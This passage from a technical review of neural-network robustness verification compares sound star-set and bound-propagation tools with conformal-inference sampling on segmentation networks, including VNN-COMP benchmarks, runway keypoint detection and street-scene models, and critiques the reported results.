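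The accuracy part of the claim has better support. On MNIST, the network with pooling and transposed convolutions scores highest on every measure. On M2NIST, the three networks with transposed convolutions have a higher mean IoU than the two without. Halving the number of ReLU layers did not reduce mean IoU, although the extra normalisation layers may have compensated.

### The relaxation factor and the comparison with MathWorks

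Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also compared relaxation factors, but on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks rather than segmentation networks. They tested four factors on two properties, with 45 cases per property, and ran MathWorks' verification product for MATLAB on the same cases.

| Method | Property 3, proved | Property 4, proved | Time for property 3 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 10 | 2 | 0.14 |
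| Approx-star | 29 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Relaxed, 25% | 8 | 6 | 0.62 |
| Relaxed, 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Relaxed, 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Relaxed, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Exact, 8 cores | 42 | 42 | 521.9 |

Even the smallest relaxation, skipping a quarter of the LPs, lost 21 of 29 proofs on property 3 and reduced the running time by only 3%. The reduction is probably so small because looser bounds in one layer make more units look unstable in the next, which creates new LPs in place of the skipped ones. Only skipping all the LPs saves much time, and then nothing can be proved.

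The loss could be much smaller on a segmentation network under a mild attack, but relaxation would also save little there because there would be few LPs to skip. Relaxation should help most with attacks between these extremes, where many ReLUs are unstable but most pixels still have wide margins. The M2NIST attack may be such a case, though Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report only one time and one set of scores for each network.

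Counting both proofs and violations, approx-star settled 67 of the 90 ACAS Xu cases. The MathWorks product settled 16 but was four to five times faster. On 50 cases from reinforcement learning, NNV settled 46 and MathWorks 31, and both took less than a tenth of a second. Neither tool settled any of the ten cases in a third set. On 30 cases with convolutional image classifiers, which the MathWorks product did not support, NNV settled 11, taking 136.5 seconds each.

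None of these cases involves segmentation. The abstract by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues lists semantic segmentation among the areas in which they compare NNV with a commercial product, but their comparison tables contain only feedforward networks and image classifiers. Tumlin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 for feedforward and convolutional networks that both tools support, again without segmentation. These results therefore don't show that NNV would also settle a higher share of cases on M2NIST.

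A comparison with other research tools would be more useful. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that VeriNet, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB (a verifier that also uses branch-and-bound) had already verified image segmentation properties in the 2022 competition. Running one of them on the two M2NIST networks would show how many of the 100 and 152 pixels are undecided because of approx-star. An attack on the same image would show how many are truly fragile.

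## The largest networks verified for every perturbation

The digit networks are far smaller than those that label street scenes or medical scans. How much larger a network sound methods can verify depends on how size is measured, and papers use at least four measures.

### Four measures of size

The parameter count is the number of learned weights, which a verifier stores only once. The verifier's computation and memory use depend mostly on the number of ReLU units, the number of output logits and the perturbation dimension.

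A very large network can be easy to verify if few of its input values can change. The 2022 competition included VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and 13.6 million neurons. According to Müller and colleagues, the attacks on it ranged from a single pixel to more than 95,000 input values. The star-set tool nnenum solved 12 of the 18 instances. It did about equally well on fully connected digit classifiers with only 512 to 1,536 ReLU units, solving 59 of 90, but there every one of the 784 pixels could change by 0.03 or 0.05.

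That comparison mixes different networks, images and time limits. An aircraft-landing network, described below, gives a cleaner one because only the attack changes.

### The Carvana benchmark

Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma, engineers at Chongqing Changan Automobile, proposed a segmentation benchmark for the 2022 competition because most existing benchmarks were for image classification. They used Carvana, a dataset of 5,088 photographs of 318 cars, and set aside one photograph of each car for testing.

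Müller and colleagues use two simplified U-Nets for images of 31 × 47 pixels. Model one has four convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. It never shrinks the image, so it lacks the encoder-decoder shape of a real U-Net. Model two adds one average pooling layer and one transposed convolution. They list between 275,000 and 373,000 neurons. The larger figure fits four full-resolution layers of 64 channels (4 × 64 × 1,457 = 372,992), which would make model one the larger network.

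The networks return the number of pixels that still match the original mask. Three of the four input channels hold the photograph's colours and the fourth holds that mask, so the same network file works for every photograph. The attack changes only the colour channels, so the perturbation has 3 × 1,457 = 4,371 dimensions.

With ε at 1/255 or 3/255, more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels must keep their labels, so at most 142 labels may change at once. That is about the number of pixels in a 12 × 12 patch. Each tool had 300 seconds per instance.

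Luo and Ma drew the test cases from photographs that the networks already label well. Model one labels at least 98.8% of the pixels correctly on 52 of the 318 test photographs, and model two reaches 99% on 44. The results describe roughly the best-labelled sixth of the test set. Luo and Ma report choosing 16 photographs, which would give 64 instances with two networks and two values of ε, but the results list 72. Eighteen photographs would give 72 instances, which at 300 seconds each would take exactly the six hours that the rules allow.

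| Tool | Instances proved, of 72 | Time on instance 38 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 2.29 |
| MN-BaB | 19 | 28.0 |
| VeriNet | 3 | 264 |

α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet all combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The other eight tools in the competition solved no instance. α,β-CROWN solved every instance that MN-BaB or VeriNet did, so running all three would not have solved any more. VeriNet's proofs took between 257 and 272 seconds, close to the time limit, so it might have found more with extra time.

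If half of the instances use each value of ε, at least three of the 39 proofs are for the larger value. No tool found a counterexample, so 33 instances remain undecided. A counterexample would have to change 143 labels in a single image. Because the perturbations are so small and the photographs are well labelled, I suspect that many of the undecided properties are true.

### Later editions of the competition

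The benchmark returned a year later but did not count towards the ranking. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists only α,β-CROWN, again with 39 proofs.

The competition has since grown, from 20 benchmarks in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) to 25 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 30 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). None of the 2026 benchmarks is for segmentation. A benchmark needed only one vote from the participating teams to count that year, and all of them got one, so presumably nobody proposed Carvana again.

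The benchmark in the 2026 list closest to semantic segmentation is cGAN, which dates from 2023. Its networks generate a camera image of a vehicle from a distance and four noise values, then estimate the distance from that image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. As with a segmentation decoder, a verifier must carry its bounds through layers that generate a whole image, but only five inputs vary and the property concerns a single number. In 2023, α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these properties and refuted 13. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the published scores do not show which networks the proofs cover.

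The 2026 list also includes object detectors from the YOLO family, which predict boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. One detector benchmark has an effective input dimension of two, and α,β-CROWN settled all 39 of its instances in 2023, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28.

### Finding runway markings

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified a much larger network with an image-sized output. The network, a U-Net from Boeing, helps an aircraft estimate its position during landing. It has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear units. Its input is a 112 × 112 greyscale image, reduced from a photograph of 4,000 × 3,096 pixels.

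The network locates 16 points on the runway: four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. For each point it returns a heatmap whose brightest pixel marks the point's position. A standard geometric algorithm then matches the 16 positions to known ground coordinates and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation.

The verifier compares pixels within each heatmap here, rather than classes at each pixel as in ordinary segmentation. The brightest pixel must stay ahead of 12,543 others, which gives 200,688 margins across the 16 points. An image counts as robust only if every margin stays positive, so one failed margin rules out the whole image, whereas in ordinary segmentation it would affect only one pixel. The property also counts a shift to the next pixel as a failure, which is strict for a heatmap of this size, although such a shift corresponds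 to about 36 × 28 pixels in the original photograph.

Kouvaros and colleagues extended the verifier VENUS, which previously handled only fully connected chains of layers, by rewriting its bound propagation for networks with skip connections. To save time, the new version first uses intervals and a fast symbolic method to find stable ReLUs, then applies tighter linear bounds to the rest. VENUS splits on unstable ReLUs and passes any remaining subproblems to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

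The tests used 20 random images, with a limit of three hours per problem. They ran on a computer with 12 cores, 128 GB of memory and a GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card.

| Change | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
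| | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise on every pixel | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The paper defines contrast as multiplying the image by a factor. The contrast ranges must be deviations from a factor of 1, because using them as the factors themselves would turn every image almost black.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, VENUS decided all 20 images for a brightness change of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. On the same network, images and computer, it verified none for noise of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, and timed out on 12. The brightness change has one coefficient and the noise has 12,544, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, since eight of the noise cases have real counterexamples.

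The proofs for noise of 10⁻⁸ have almost no practical value, because that noise is about 390,000 times smaller than a grey level. Single-precision numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel in that range and rounding gives back the original value. Kouvaros and colleagues describe their ranges as containing the transition from proofs to failures, but the tested noise sizes jump from 10⁻⁸ to 0.001, so the transition could be anywhere across five orders of magnitude.

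At a noise level of 0.01, VENUS proved every image robust when the noise was restricted to rectangular neighbourhoods of size 2 around the points, but it proved none robust when the neighbourhoods were of size 64.

### Segmentation networks with sound results

The table lists these results with those for the digit networks and the kidney network of Stuart and Duggirala. The last two rows show the same runway network under different attacks. This network is a borderline case because the property being verified concerns positions rather than labels.

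| Network and source | Input size | Parameters | ReLU units | Outputs | Perturbation dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks, Pal and colleagues | 28 × 28 | – | – | 8,624 | 1 to 5 | RV above 99.98% on average |
| M2NIST, dilated, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 64 × 84 | – | – | 59,136 | up to 150 | RV 97.2%, one image |
| M2NIST, transposed, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 64 × 84 | – | – | 59,136 | up to 150 | RV 98.14%, one image |
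| Carvana, two networks, Müller and colleagues | 31 × 47, colour | under 1M | 275k to 373k | one count | 4,371 | 39 of 72 proved |
| Kidney, Stuart and Duggirala | 32 × 32 × 32 | – | about 460k | 32,768 | 1, or one per bright voxel | part of the voxels undecided |
| Runway points, Kouvaros and colleagues | 112 × 112 | about 2M | about 1.6M | 250,880 | 1 | 16 of 20 at brightness ±0.05 |
| Same network, noise | 112 × 112 | about 2M | about 1.6M | 250,880 | 12,544 | 20 of 20 at 10⁻⁸, none at 0.001 |

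(The output count for the runway network uses the 20 channels that Kouvaros and colleagues give for the output space. The 16 heatmaps alone have 200,704 values.)

The runway network is the largest by parameters, ReLU units and outputs. Carvana has the strongest sound result against an attack on every pixel, since ε = 1/255 is a full grey level, but its proofs only bound how many pixels are safe and do not identify them. M2NIST is still the largest case with proofs about individual pixels of a two-dimensional image.

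The 2025 kidney study is the most recent entry and the only medical one. No network in the table labels street scenes or railway tracks. To verify segmentation of lung X-rays, Tumlin and colleagues use sampling in the 2026 version of NNV, arguing that exact verification is infeasible for images of this size. That is a weaker reason for sampling than it seems, because the sound results above come from methods that don't need exact sets.

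### Networks that ran out of memory

The NNV documentation reports that both α,β-CROWN and star reachability ran out of memory on five larger segmentation networks. The last column below gives the memory needed to store a dense star set of the logits alone, assuming single precision, independent changes to every input value, and colour input for the two street-scene datasets.

| Network | Images | Parameters | Logits | Star set of the logits |
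|---|---|---|---|---|
| m2nist_dc | M2NIST digits | 6.8M | 59,136 | 1.3 GB |
| UNet1 | lung X-rays | 14.8M | 262,144 | 275 GB |
| UNet2 | retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5M | 92,416 | 34 GB |
| BiSeNet | street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5M | 8,294,400 | 69 TB |
| HRNetV2 | street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9M | 2,490,368 | 3.9 TB |

The documentation does not specify the computer that produced the errors, the number of pixels that could change, the size of ε, or the tools' settings. Without those details, the reported errors are hard to reproduce and cannot establish a maximum network size. The computer that Tumlin and colleagues describe was for their own experiments.

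Parameter count cannot explain the errors. Four tools proved properties of VGG16 in 2022, and it has twice as many parameters as HRNetV2. The networks in the table also rank differently by parameter count than by star-set size.

The failure on the smallest case, m2nist_dc, is the most puzzling. Its name suggests a dilated network, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified a dilated M2NIST network with star sets in under a minute on a desktop computer. If the two are the same network, a larger attack or different settings must explain the failure. The documentation does not connect them, so this is a guess.

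### Limits of methods and limits of tools

When an attack can change every pixel, the memory that star sets need is enough to explain most of the failures. Four of the five networks would need at least 34 GB for the logits alone, before counting the wider layers inside the network or the generators that unstable ReLUs add. A better dense implementation would still need this memory, and sparse storage helps a U-Net only on large images.

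The errors with α,β-CROWN are harder to interpret, because backward bounds can run in small batches. An error may mean only that the batch was too large, that the run stored separate slopes for many margins, or that the tool could not use patches for some layer. But a run that avoids the error may be impractically long, as the earlier estimate of 66 hours for one street scene suggests.

In other cases the tools were clearly the obstacle. The 2022 VGG16 benchmark left out attacks on every pixel because the shared parser for specification files could not handle them. The 2023 version included attacks on all 150,528 input values. VENUS could not accept the runway U-Net until Kouvaros and colleagues rewrote it. nnenum's developers report that in 2026 they reduced the memory it uses for convolutions and added some support for residual connections, but Ladner and colleagues do not say how much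 memory this saved.

According to the same report, only the sampling mode of NNV's competition entry runs on a graphics processor. The star methods run on the main processor, so main memory matters more for NNV than graphics memory.

Writing a new verifier is also getting easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the tool vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It combines star sets, zonotopes and optimised linear bounds, and it came second in 2026. Missing layer types are therefore likely to become less of a problem.

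A test with a single brightness coefficient would help separate the two kinds of limit. For HRNetV2, the star set of the logits would then start with one generator and take about 20 MB. If a tool still ran out of memory, the cause could be unstable ReLUs, each of which adds a generator, but not the size of the perturbation set. On the CamVid network, each generator takes 33 MB at the output, so a thousand unstable units would fill a 32 GB graphics card even with a one-dimensional attack.

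## Probabilistic reachable sets for larger networks

Sound tools ran out of memory on the U-Nets for lung X-rays and retinal scans and on the street-scene network BiSeNet. Hashemi and colleagues used sampling to obtain guarantees for these three networks and for HRNetV2, a larger street-scene network. Their method runs the network on thousands of randomly altered images, rather than following a perturbation through the layers, and uses a statistical technique called conformal inference to bound the outputs for images it has not sampled. The guarantee allows the outputs for a small share of images to fall outside the bounds.

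### Conformal inference

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the perturbation set, for example the uniform one, and draw m altered images from it independently.
2. Run the network on each image and compute a score, a single number for how far the output lies from some reference output.
3. Sort the scores and take a high-ranked one, such as the second-largest, as the bound.

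Only one of the m calibration images exceeded the bound, so the next image from the same distribution will probably stay within it. The coverage is the probability that it does. An unlucky calibration set can give a bound that is too low, so the guarantee also includes a confidence, which is the probability that the calibration data yield a bound with at least the stated coverage.

For three of the four networks, Hashemi and colleagues use 8,000 samples and the second-largest score, and report coverage of 0.999 at confidence 0.997. This is easy to check. Let s be the score that exactly 0.1% of all possible draws exceed. A bound of s or more covers at least 99.9% of draws, so the guarantee fails only if the second-largest score is below s. That happens when at most one of the 8,000 samples exceeds s:

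- The chance that none does is 0.999^8000, or about 0.0003.
- The chance that exactly one does is 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999, or about 0.0027.

The two add up to 0.003, so the confidence is 0.997. Taking the largest score instead would raise the confidence to 0.9997 but loosen the bound.

Neither the network nor the image size appears in this calculation. The number of samples depends only on the coverage and confidence that the user wants, as these published settings show, all with the second-largest score as the bound:

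| Samples | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 921 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| 8,464,287 | 0.999998 | 0.9999992 |

Hashemi and colleagues list a confidence of 0.997 for the 921 samples they use on HRNetV2, but the formula gives 0.999. Reducing the share of exceptions tenfold takes roughly ten times as many samples, and no finite number of samples reduces it to zero.

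### A box around the outputs

A segmentation network returns millions of logits, and conformal inference needs one score. Hashemi and colleagues first run the network on a separate training set of altered images. From it they take the average c(k) of each logit k and the largest distance τ(k) between that logit and its average. The score of a calibration image is then

R = the largest value of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ(k) over all logits k

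If R* is the bound on the score, every logit of a new image lies between c(k) − τ(k)·R* and c(k) + τ(k)·R*, with the stated coverage and confidence. This holds for all logits at once because R is a maximum. Bounding each logit separately and adding up the chances of failure would require many more samples. For BiSeNet's 8.3 million logits, keeping the total chance of failure to 0.001 would allow each logit a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰, which would require more than 60 billion samples.

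Suppose the logit for sky at some pixel averages 0.70 in the training set and deviates from that average by at most 0.04, while the logit for tree averages 0.52 and deviates by at most 0.02. With R* = 1.1, the intervals are [0.656, 0.744] and [0.498, 0.542], and the pixel is robust. With R* = 6, they are [0.46, 0.94] and [0.40, 0.64], which overlap, so the pixel is unknown. A single logit elsewhere in the image can cause this change if it deviates far more than it did in training, because R* applies to the whole image.

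Such logits become more likely as the output grows. With 4,000 training images, a given logit of a new image has a chance of about 1 in 4,000 of deviating further than it did on any training image. Among 8.3 million logits, about 2,000 will do so on average, and the most extreme of them determines the score. Hashemi and colleagues also attribute the looseness of the box in high dimensions to two other causes: a box cannot follow the shape of the real output set, and many more output distributions are compatible with the same calibration data.

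The box works well on a network with few outputs. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on a classifier-like network with 60 hidden layers, 784 inputs and two outputs, using the third-largest of 200,000 scores as the bound. Of a million new random inputs, 13 gave outputs outside the box, compared with the 15 expected on average from the theory.

### A surrogate network and its errors

The surrogate method, which Hashemi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, aims for a tighter set. It puts the box around the errors of an approximation, since errors are usually much smaller than the outputs themselves. Hashemi and colleagues proceed as follows:

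1. Fit a small network or a linear model, the surrogate, that imitates the segmentation network on the perturbation set.
2. Compute the surrogate's reachable set soundly, which is feasible because the surrogate is simple.
3. Use conformal inference to find a box that contains the difference between the two networks' outputs.
4. Widen the surrogate's reachable set by that box, adding every point of one set to every point of the other (their Minkowski sum).

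Sampling affects only the third step. If the error for a new image lies in the error box, the output lies in the widened set, so the box's coverage and confidence also hold for the widened set. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) applies the same idea to dynamical systems, training a ReLU surrogate on simulated trajectories and writing the error box as a star set.

The surrogate fails when many pixels change independently. In the largest darkening attack on BiSeNet, 41,472 pixels vary in three colour channels each, which gives 124,416 coefficients. A linear surrogate needs a weight for every coefficient, but 4,000 training images give only 4,000 equations per logit. Even if the segmentation network were exactly linear over the perturbation set, which is the best possible case, a minimum-norm least-squares fit would explain only about 3% of a logit's variance on new images (4,000/124,416). The errors would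 be almost as large as the changes in the logits, and the widened set would include the surrogate's own range as well as these errors. The surrogate's star set would also take about 4 TB in dense storage. With five changed pixels there are only 15 coefficients, and the same training set is ample.

### Clipping to the convex hull

In September 2025, Hashemi and colleagues published a way to build a surrogate without training a network to imitate the original. They form the convex hull of the network's outputs on the sampled training images, which is the set of all weighted averages of those outputs with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A "clipping block" then leaves every output inside the hull unchanged and moves any other output to the nearest point of the hull. The surrogate is the original network followed by this block. It still runs the original network, so it saves no computation,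 but its outputs cannot leave the hull. The hull is a star set with one coefficient per training image, so the method does not have to propagate a set through the layers, and the number of changed pixels no longer affects the size of the set.

For a single logit, the hull is just the range seen in training. If the sky logit ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, an output of 0.70 has no error and an output of 0.75 has an error of 0.01. Conformal inference bounds these errors, which gives an interval for each logit:

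c(k) + lb(k) − σ(k) ≤ y(k) ≤ c(k) + ub(k) + σ(k)

Here lb(k) and ub(k) are the lowest and highest values of logit k in the hull, c(k) is now the average error, and σ(k) is the half-width of the error interval, which is again a scale for that logit times the common bound R*. In the earlier example, if the average errors are zero, the error scales are 0.004 for sky and 0.002 for tree, and R* is again 6, then the sky interval is [0.636, 0.764] and the tree interval is [0.488, 0.552]. The intervals don't overlap, so the pixel is labeled robust, whereas the plain box left it unknown.

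Anyone implementing the method should use the intervals, because the paper's other description of the error box, as a sum of generators, is wrong. It requires the coefficients to be positive and add up to 1, which gives a much smaller set that excludes most of the errors in the box. Each coefficient should instead range independently from −1 to 1.

Finding the nearest point of a hull in 8.3 million dimensions takes too much computation. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compress the outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training outputs vary most. They find these directions one at a time by gradient ascent and remove each from the data before searching for the next. They clip the outputs in the compressed space, then return the result to full size with a matrix multiplication. Any variation that the chosen directions miss counts as error and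 widens the intervals.

The nearest point in the hull is the one that minimizes the largest coordinate difference from the compressed output, so clipping one output means solving a linear program with one weight per training image. Using Euclidean distance instead gives a quadratic program, which ran out of memory on the retinal scans on a machine with 540 GB. The hull keeps all of the roughly 4,000 training points because nearly every point is a vertex in high dimensions.

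In the last step, Hashemi and colleagues project the set onto each logit and compare intervals. Like any interval test, this loses the dependence between logits that the hull preserves. A test on the margin between two logits would be easy to add. The smallest margin over a hull occurs at a corner, so a verifier could take the smallest margin among the 4,000 compressed training outputs and subtract the possible errors of both logits. For BiSeNet, this takes about 30 billion subtractions per image, which is little work for a graphics processor.

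### Results on four networks

| Network | Images | Input | Parameters | Method | Coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1 | lung X-rays | 512 × 512, grey | 14.8M | clipping | 0.999 | 5.6 min |
| UNet2 | retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 304 × 304, grey | 5.5M | clipping | 0.999 | 9.8 min |
| BiSeNet | street scenes (CamVid) | 720 × 960, colour | 12.5M | clipping | 0.999 | 18.3 min |
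| HRNetV2 | street scenes (Cityscapes) | 1024 × 2048, colour | 65.9M | box | 0.99 | 3.5 min |

Hashemi and colleagues report a confidence of 0.997 for all four networks. They ran α,β-CROWN and NNV's star methods on the same computer, with 48 GB of graphics memory and 512 GB of main memory, and both ran out of memory on the first three networks. They describe the hardware, which the NNV documentation omits, but not the settings of the sound tools. HRNetV2's time is short because its weaker guarantee needs 921 calibration samples instead of 8,000. HRNetV2 also returns its labels on a 256 × 512 grid, a quarter of the input's height and width.

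The running time depends mostly on how long the network takes to process an image, and hardly on the size or dimension of the perturbation. This is the method's main advantage over star sets and bound propagation. The method is still slow for routine use, since the 200 CamVid test images take 61 hours for one attack setting, at 18.3 minutes each.

One of the two forms of perturbation darkens randomly chosen pixels that are brighter than 150 in every channel, up to 6% of the image. Each channel of each chosen pixel varies independently. Hashemi and colleagues give the strength as e = 5/255 but do not explain how e sets the range, which ends at full darkening, where the value is zero. If e works as in Stuart and Duggirala's attack on kidney scans, every chosen pixel turns almost black and e only sets how much brightness may remain.

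The other form changes the whole image. For the retinal scans, every pixel may change by up to a fixed amount. For the X-rays and street scenes, the limit applies to the L2 norm of the change. One of the plotted limits for CamVid is 0.588, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 2,073,600 input values, this changes each by a tenth of a grey level, and random samples from the set are spread out in almost this way. An attacker could instead put the whole 0.588, or 150 grey levels, into one channel of one pixel.

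Hashemi and colleagues publish the average RV over 200 test images only as curves. The curves need some care because each image has its own calibration set, which has a 0.3% chance of giving less than the stated coverage. On average, 0.6 of the 200 images will fall short.

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compare their method with randomized smoothing and report less conservative results. The two methods are not directly comparable, because randomized smoothing certifies a different network, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size. The certificate is probabilistic only because the vote is estimated from random samples.

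### A million more samples

To measure how loose their reachable sets are, Hashemi and colleagues ran BiSeNet on a million further randomly perturbed versions of one CamVid photograph, with about 41,470 darkened pixels and e = 5/255. They compared the range of each logit across these images with its computed interval. Summed over all logits, the observed ranges were 53% as wide as the computed intervals.

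About three images in a million left the intervals. Hashemi and colleagues read this non-zero figure as a sign that the set is not very conservative, but the guarantee permits 1,000 in a million, and about 250 should exceed a bound at the second-largest of 8,000 scores on average. The difference probably comes from projecting the set onto separate logits, because an output can leave the widened hull and still lie inside every interval. If so, testing differences between logits could make the check less conservative.

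This check uses one photograph and draws its images from the same distribution as the calibration data. It measures how tight the intervals are for random images and cannot measure how close an attacker could get to the edge of the perturbation set.

### An attacker does not draw at random

Conformal inference makes no assumption about the shape of the output distribution, but its guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. The guarantee therefore does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses to do the most damage, however improbable they are under that distribution.

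Suppose a pixel's label changes only in a small region of the perturbation set, and the scores are also highest there. The bound computed from 8,000 samples accounts for this region only if at least two of them fall in it.

| Share of the probability in the harmful region | Expected samples in it | Chance that the bound misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.3% |
| 0.05% | 4 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 81% |
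| 0.0001% | 0.008 | 99.997% |

A training image that lands in the region would also widen the set. With 4,000 training images, the 81% in the third row falls to 54%. In the remaining cases, the method can report the pixel as robust even though an attacker can flip its label. The guarantee is still true, because more than 99.9% of random draws keep the label.

The shares in the table are generous. When many pixels vary independently, the harmful region can be far smaller, even if a mild attack reaches it. Take a pixel whose margin over the next class is

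0.1 + (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₀₀₀₀) / 10,000, with each λ between −1 and 1

For uniform random draws, the 10,000 terms nearly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.006. The margins of 8,000 samples lie roughly between 0.08 and 0.12, so a sampling method marks the pixel as robust. An attacker can make the margin negative by setting every λ to −0.11, about a tenth of the permitted change, but a random draw does so with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. A million samples would reach only about 3% of the way to the worst case, and intervals twice as wide would reach 6%. If each λ is instead drawn at random from the two extremes, −1 and 1, the label still flips with a probability of only about 10⁻²³.

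Real networks are less uniform than this example. If a few pixels dominate a logit, random draws come closer to the worst case. But the example shows how a network can score well under a random perturbation of 100,000 dimensions and badly under an attack of the same size. A sampled RV can also exceed the exact RV, although one computed by a sound verifier never does, because sampling only bounds the share of labels that a randomly drawn image keeps in 99.9% of cases.

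### What the authors answer, and possible repairs

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that sound guarantees are often preferable, but argue that their probabilistic guarantee is more useful than none, since the sound tools do not finish on networks of this size. This is a good argument when the perturbation really is random, as with sensor noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel. A distribution that models the noise well gives the guarantee a clear meaning. But sampling from a noise distribution does not establish whether an attacker could change the segmentation, so that question remains open when the sound tools fail.

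*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) and *PCA-DDReach* relax the requirement that new inputs follow the calibration distribution. They use robust conformal inference, which adjusts the bound for a limited shift between the two distributions. This helps when a simulator differs somewhat from the real system, but does little against an attacker who always submits the same worst image. The shift can be measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. A shift of 0.01 can lower the coverage from 0.999 to 0.989 at worst. A distribution concentrated on a single image is at distance 1 from a uniform one, so no coverage is guaranteed.

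Two changes would bring the method closer to covering the inputs an attacker would choose, though neither would make it sound. The guarantee holds however the training images are chosen, as long as they are independent of the calibration data. A user could therefore run an ordinary attack first and add the worst images it finds to the training set. The hull would then contain the outputs of those images, up to the loss from compression, and most pixels that the attack flips would become unknown. The calibration images could also come from an attack that starts at random points. Conformal inference would then bound how often a new run of that attack produces an output outside the set, but a stronger attack could still do so more often.

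### The probabilistic mode in NNV

The 2026 version of NNV includes conformal inference as a mode separate from its star methods. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition, using three randomly chosen properties from the benchmark's 72 and perturbations of 1/255. The tool first searches randomly for counterexamples, then fits a surrogate and bounds its error. It verified all three properties in 111 to 132 seconds each on a GPU.

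Each property required 9,230 calibration samples, the smallest number that achieves a coverage and a confidence of 0.999 when the second-largest score is the bound. Memory grows with the number of outputs, and checking a property requires solving a linear program for every output constraint, so this method would be much harder to apply to a segmentation network with millions of logits than to a detector.

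Tumlin and colleagues state that the set computed in this mode is not an over-approximation and may omit the outputs of some inputs. Because the set has the same star format as a sound one, a single analysis can combine sound and probabilistic steps, but even one probabilistic step makes the final verdict probabilistic.

In both modes, the tool reports "UNSAT" when the computed set does not touch the unsafe region. In the sound mode, this proves the property for every input. In the probabilistic mode, the property holds only with the stated coverage and confidence, for inputs from the sampling distribution. Anyone reporting this verdict should therefore include the mode, the distribution, the coverage and the confidence.
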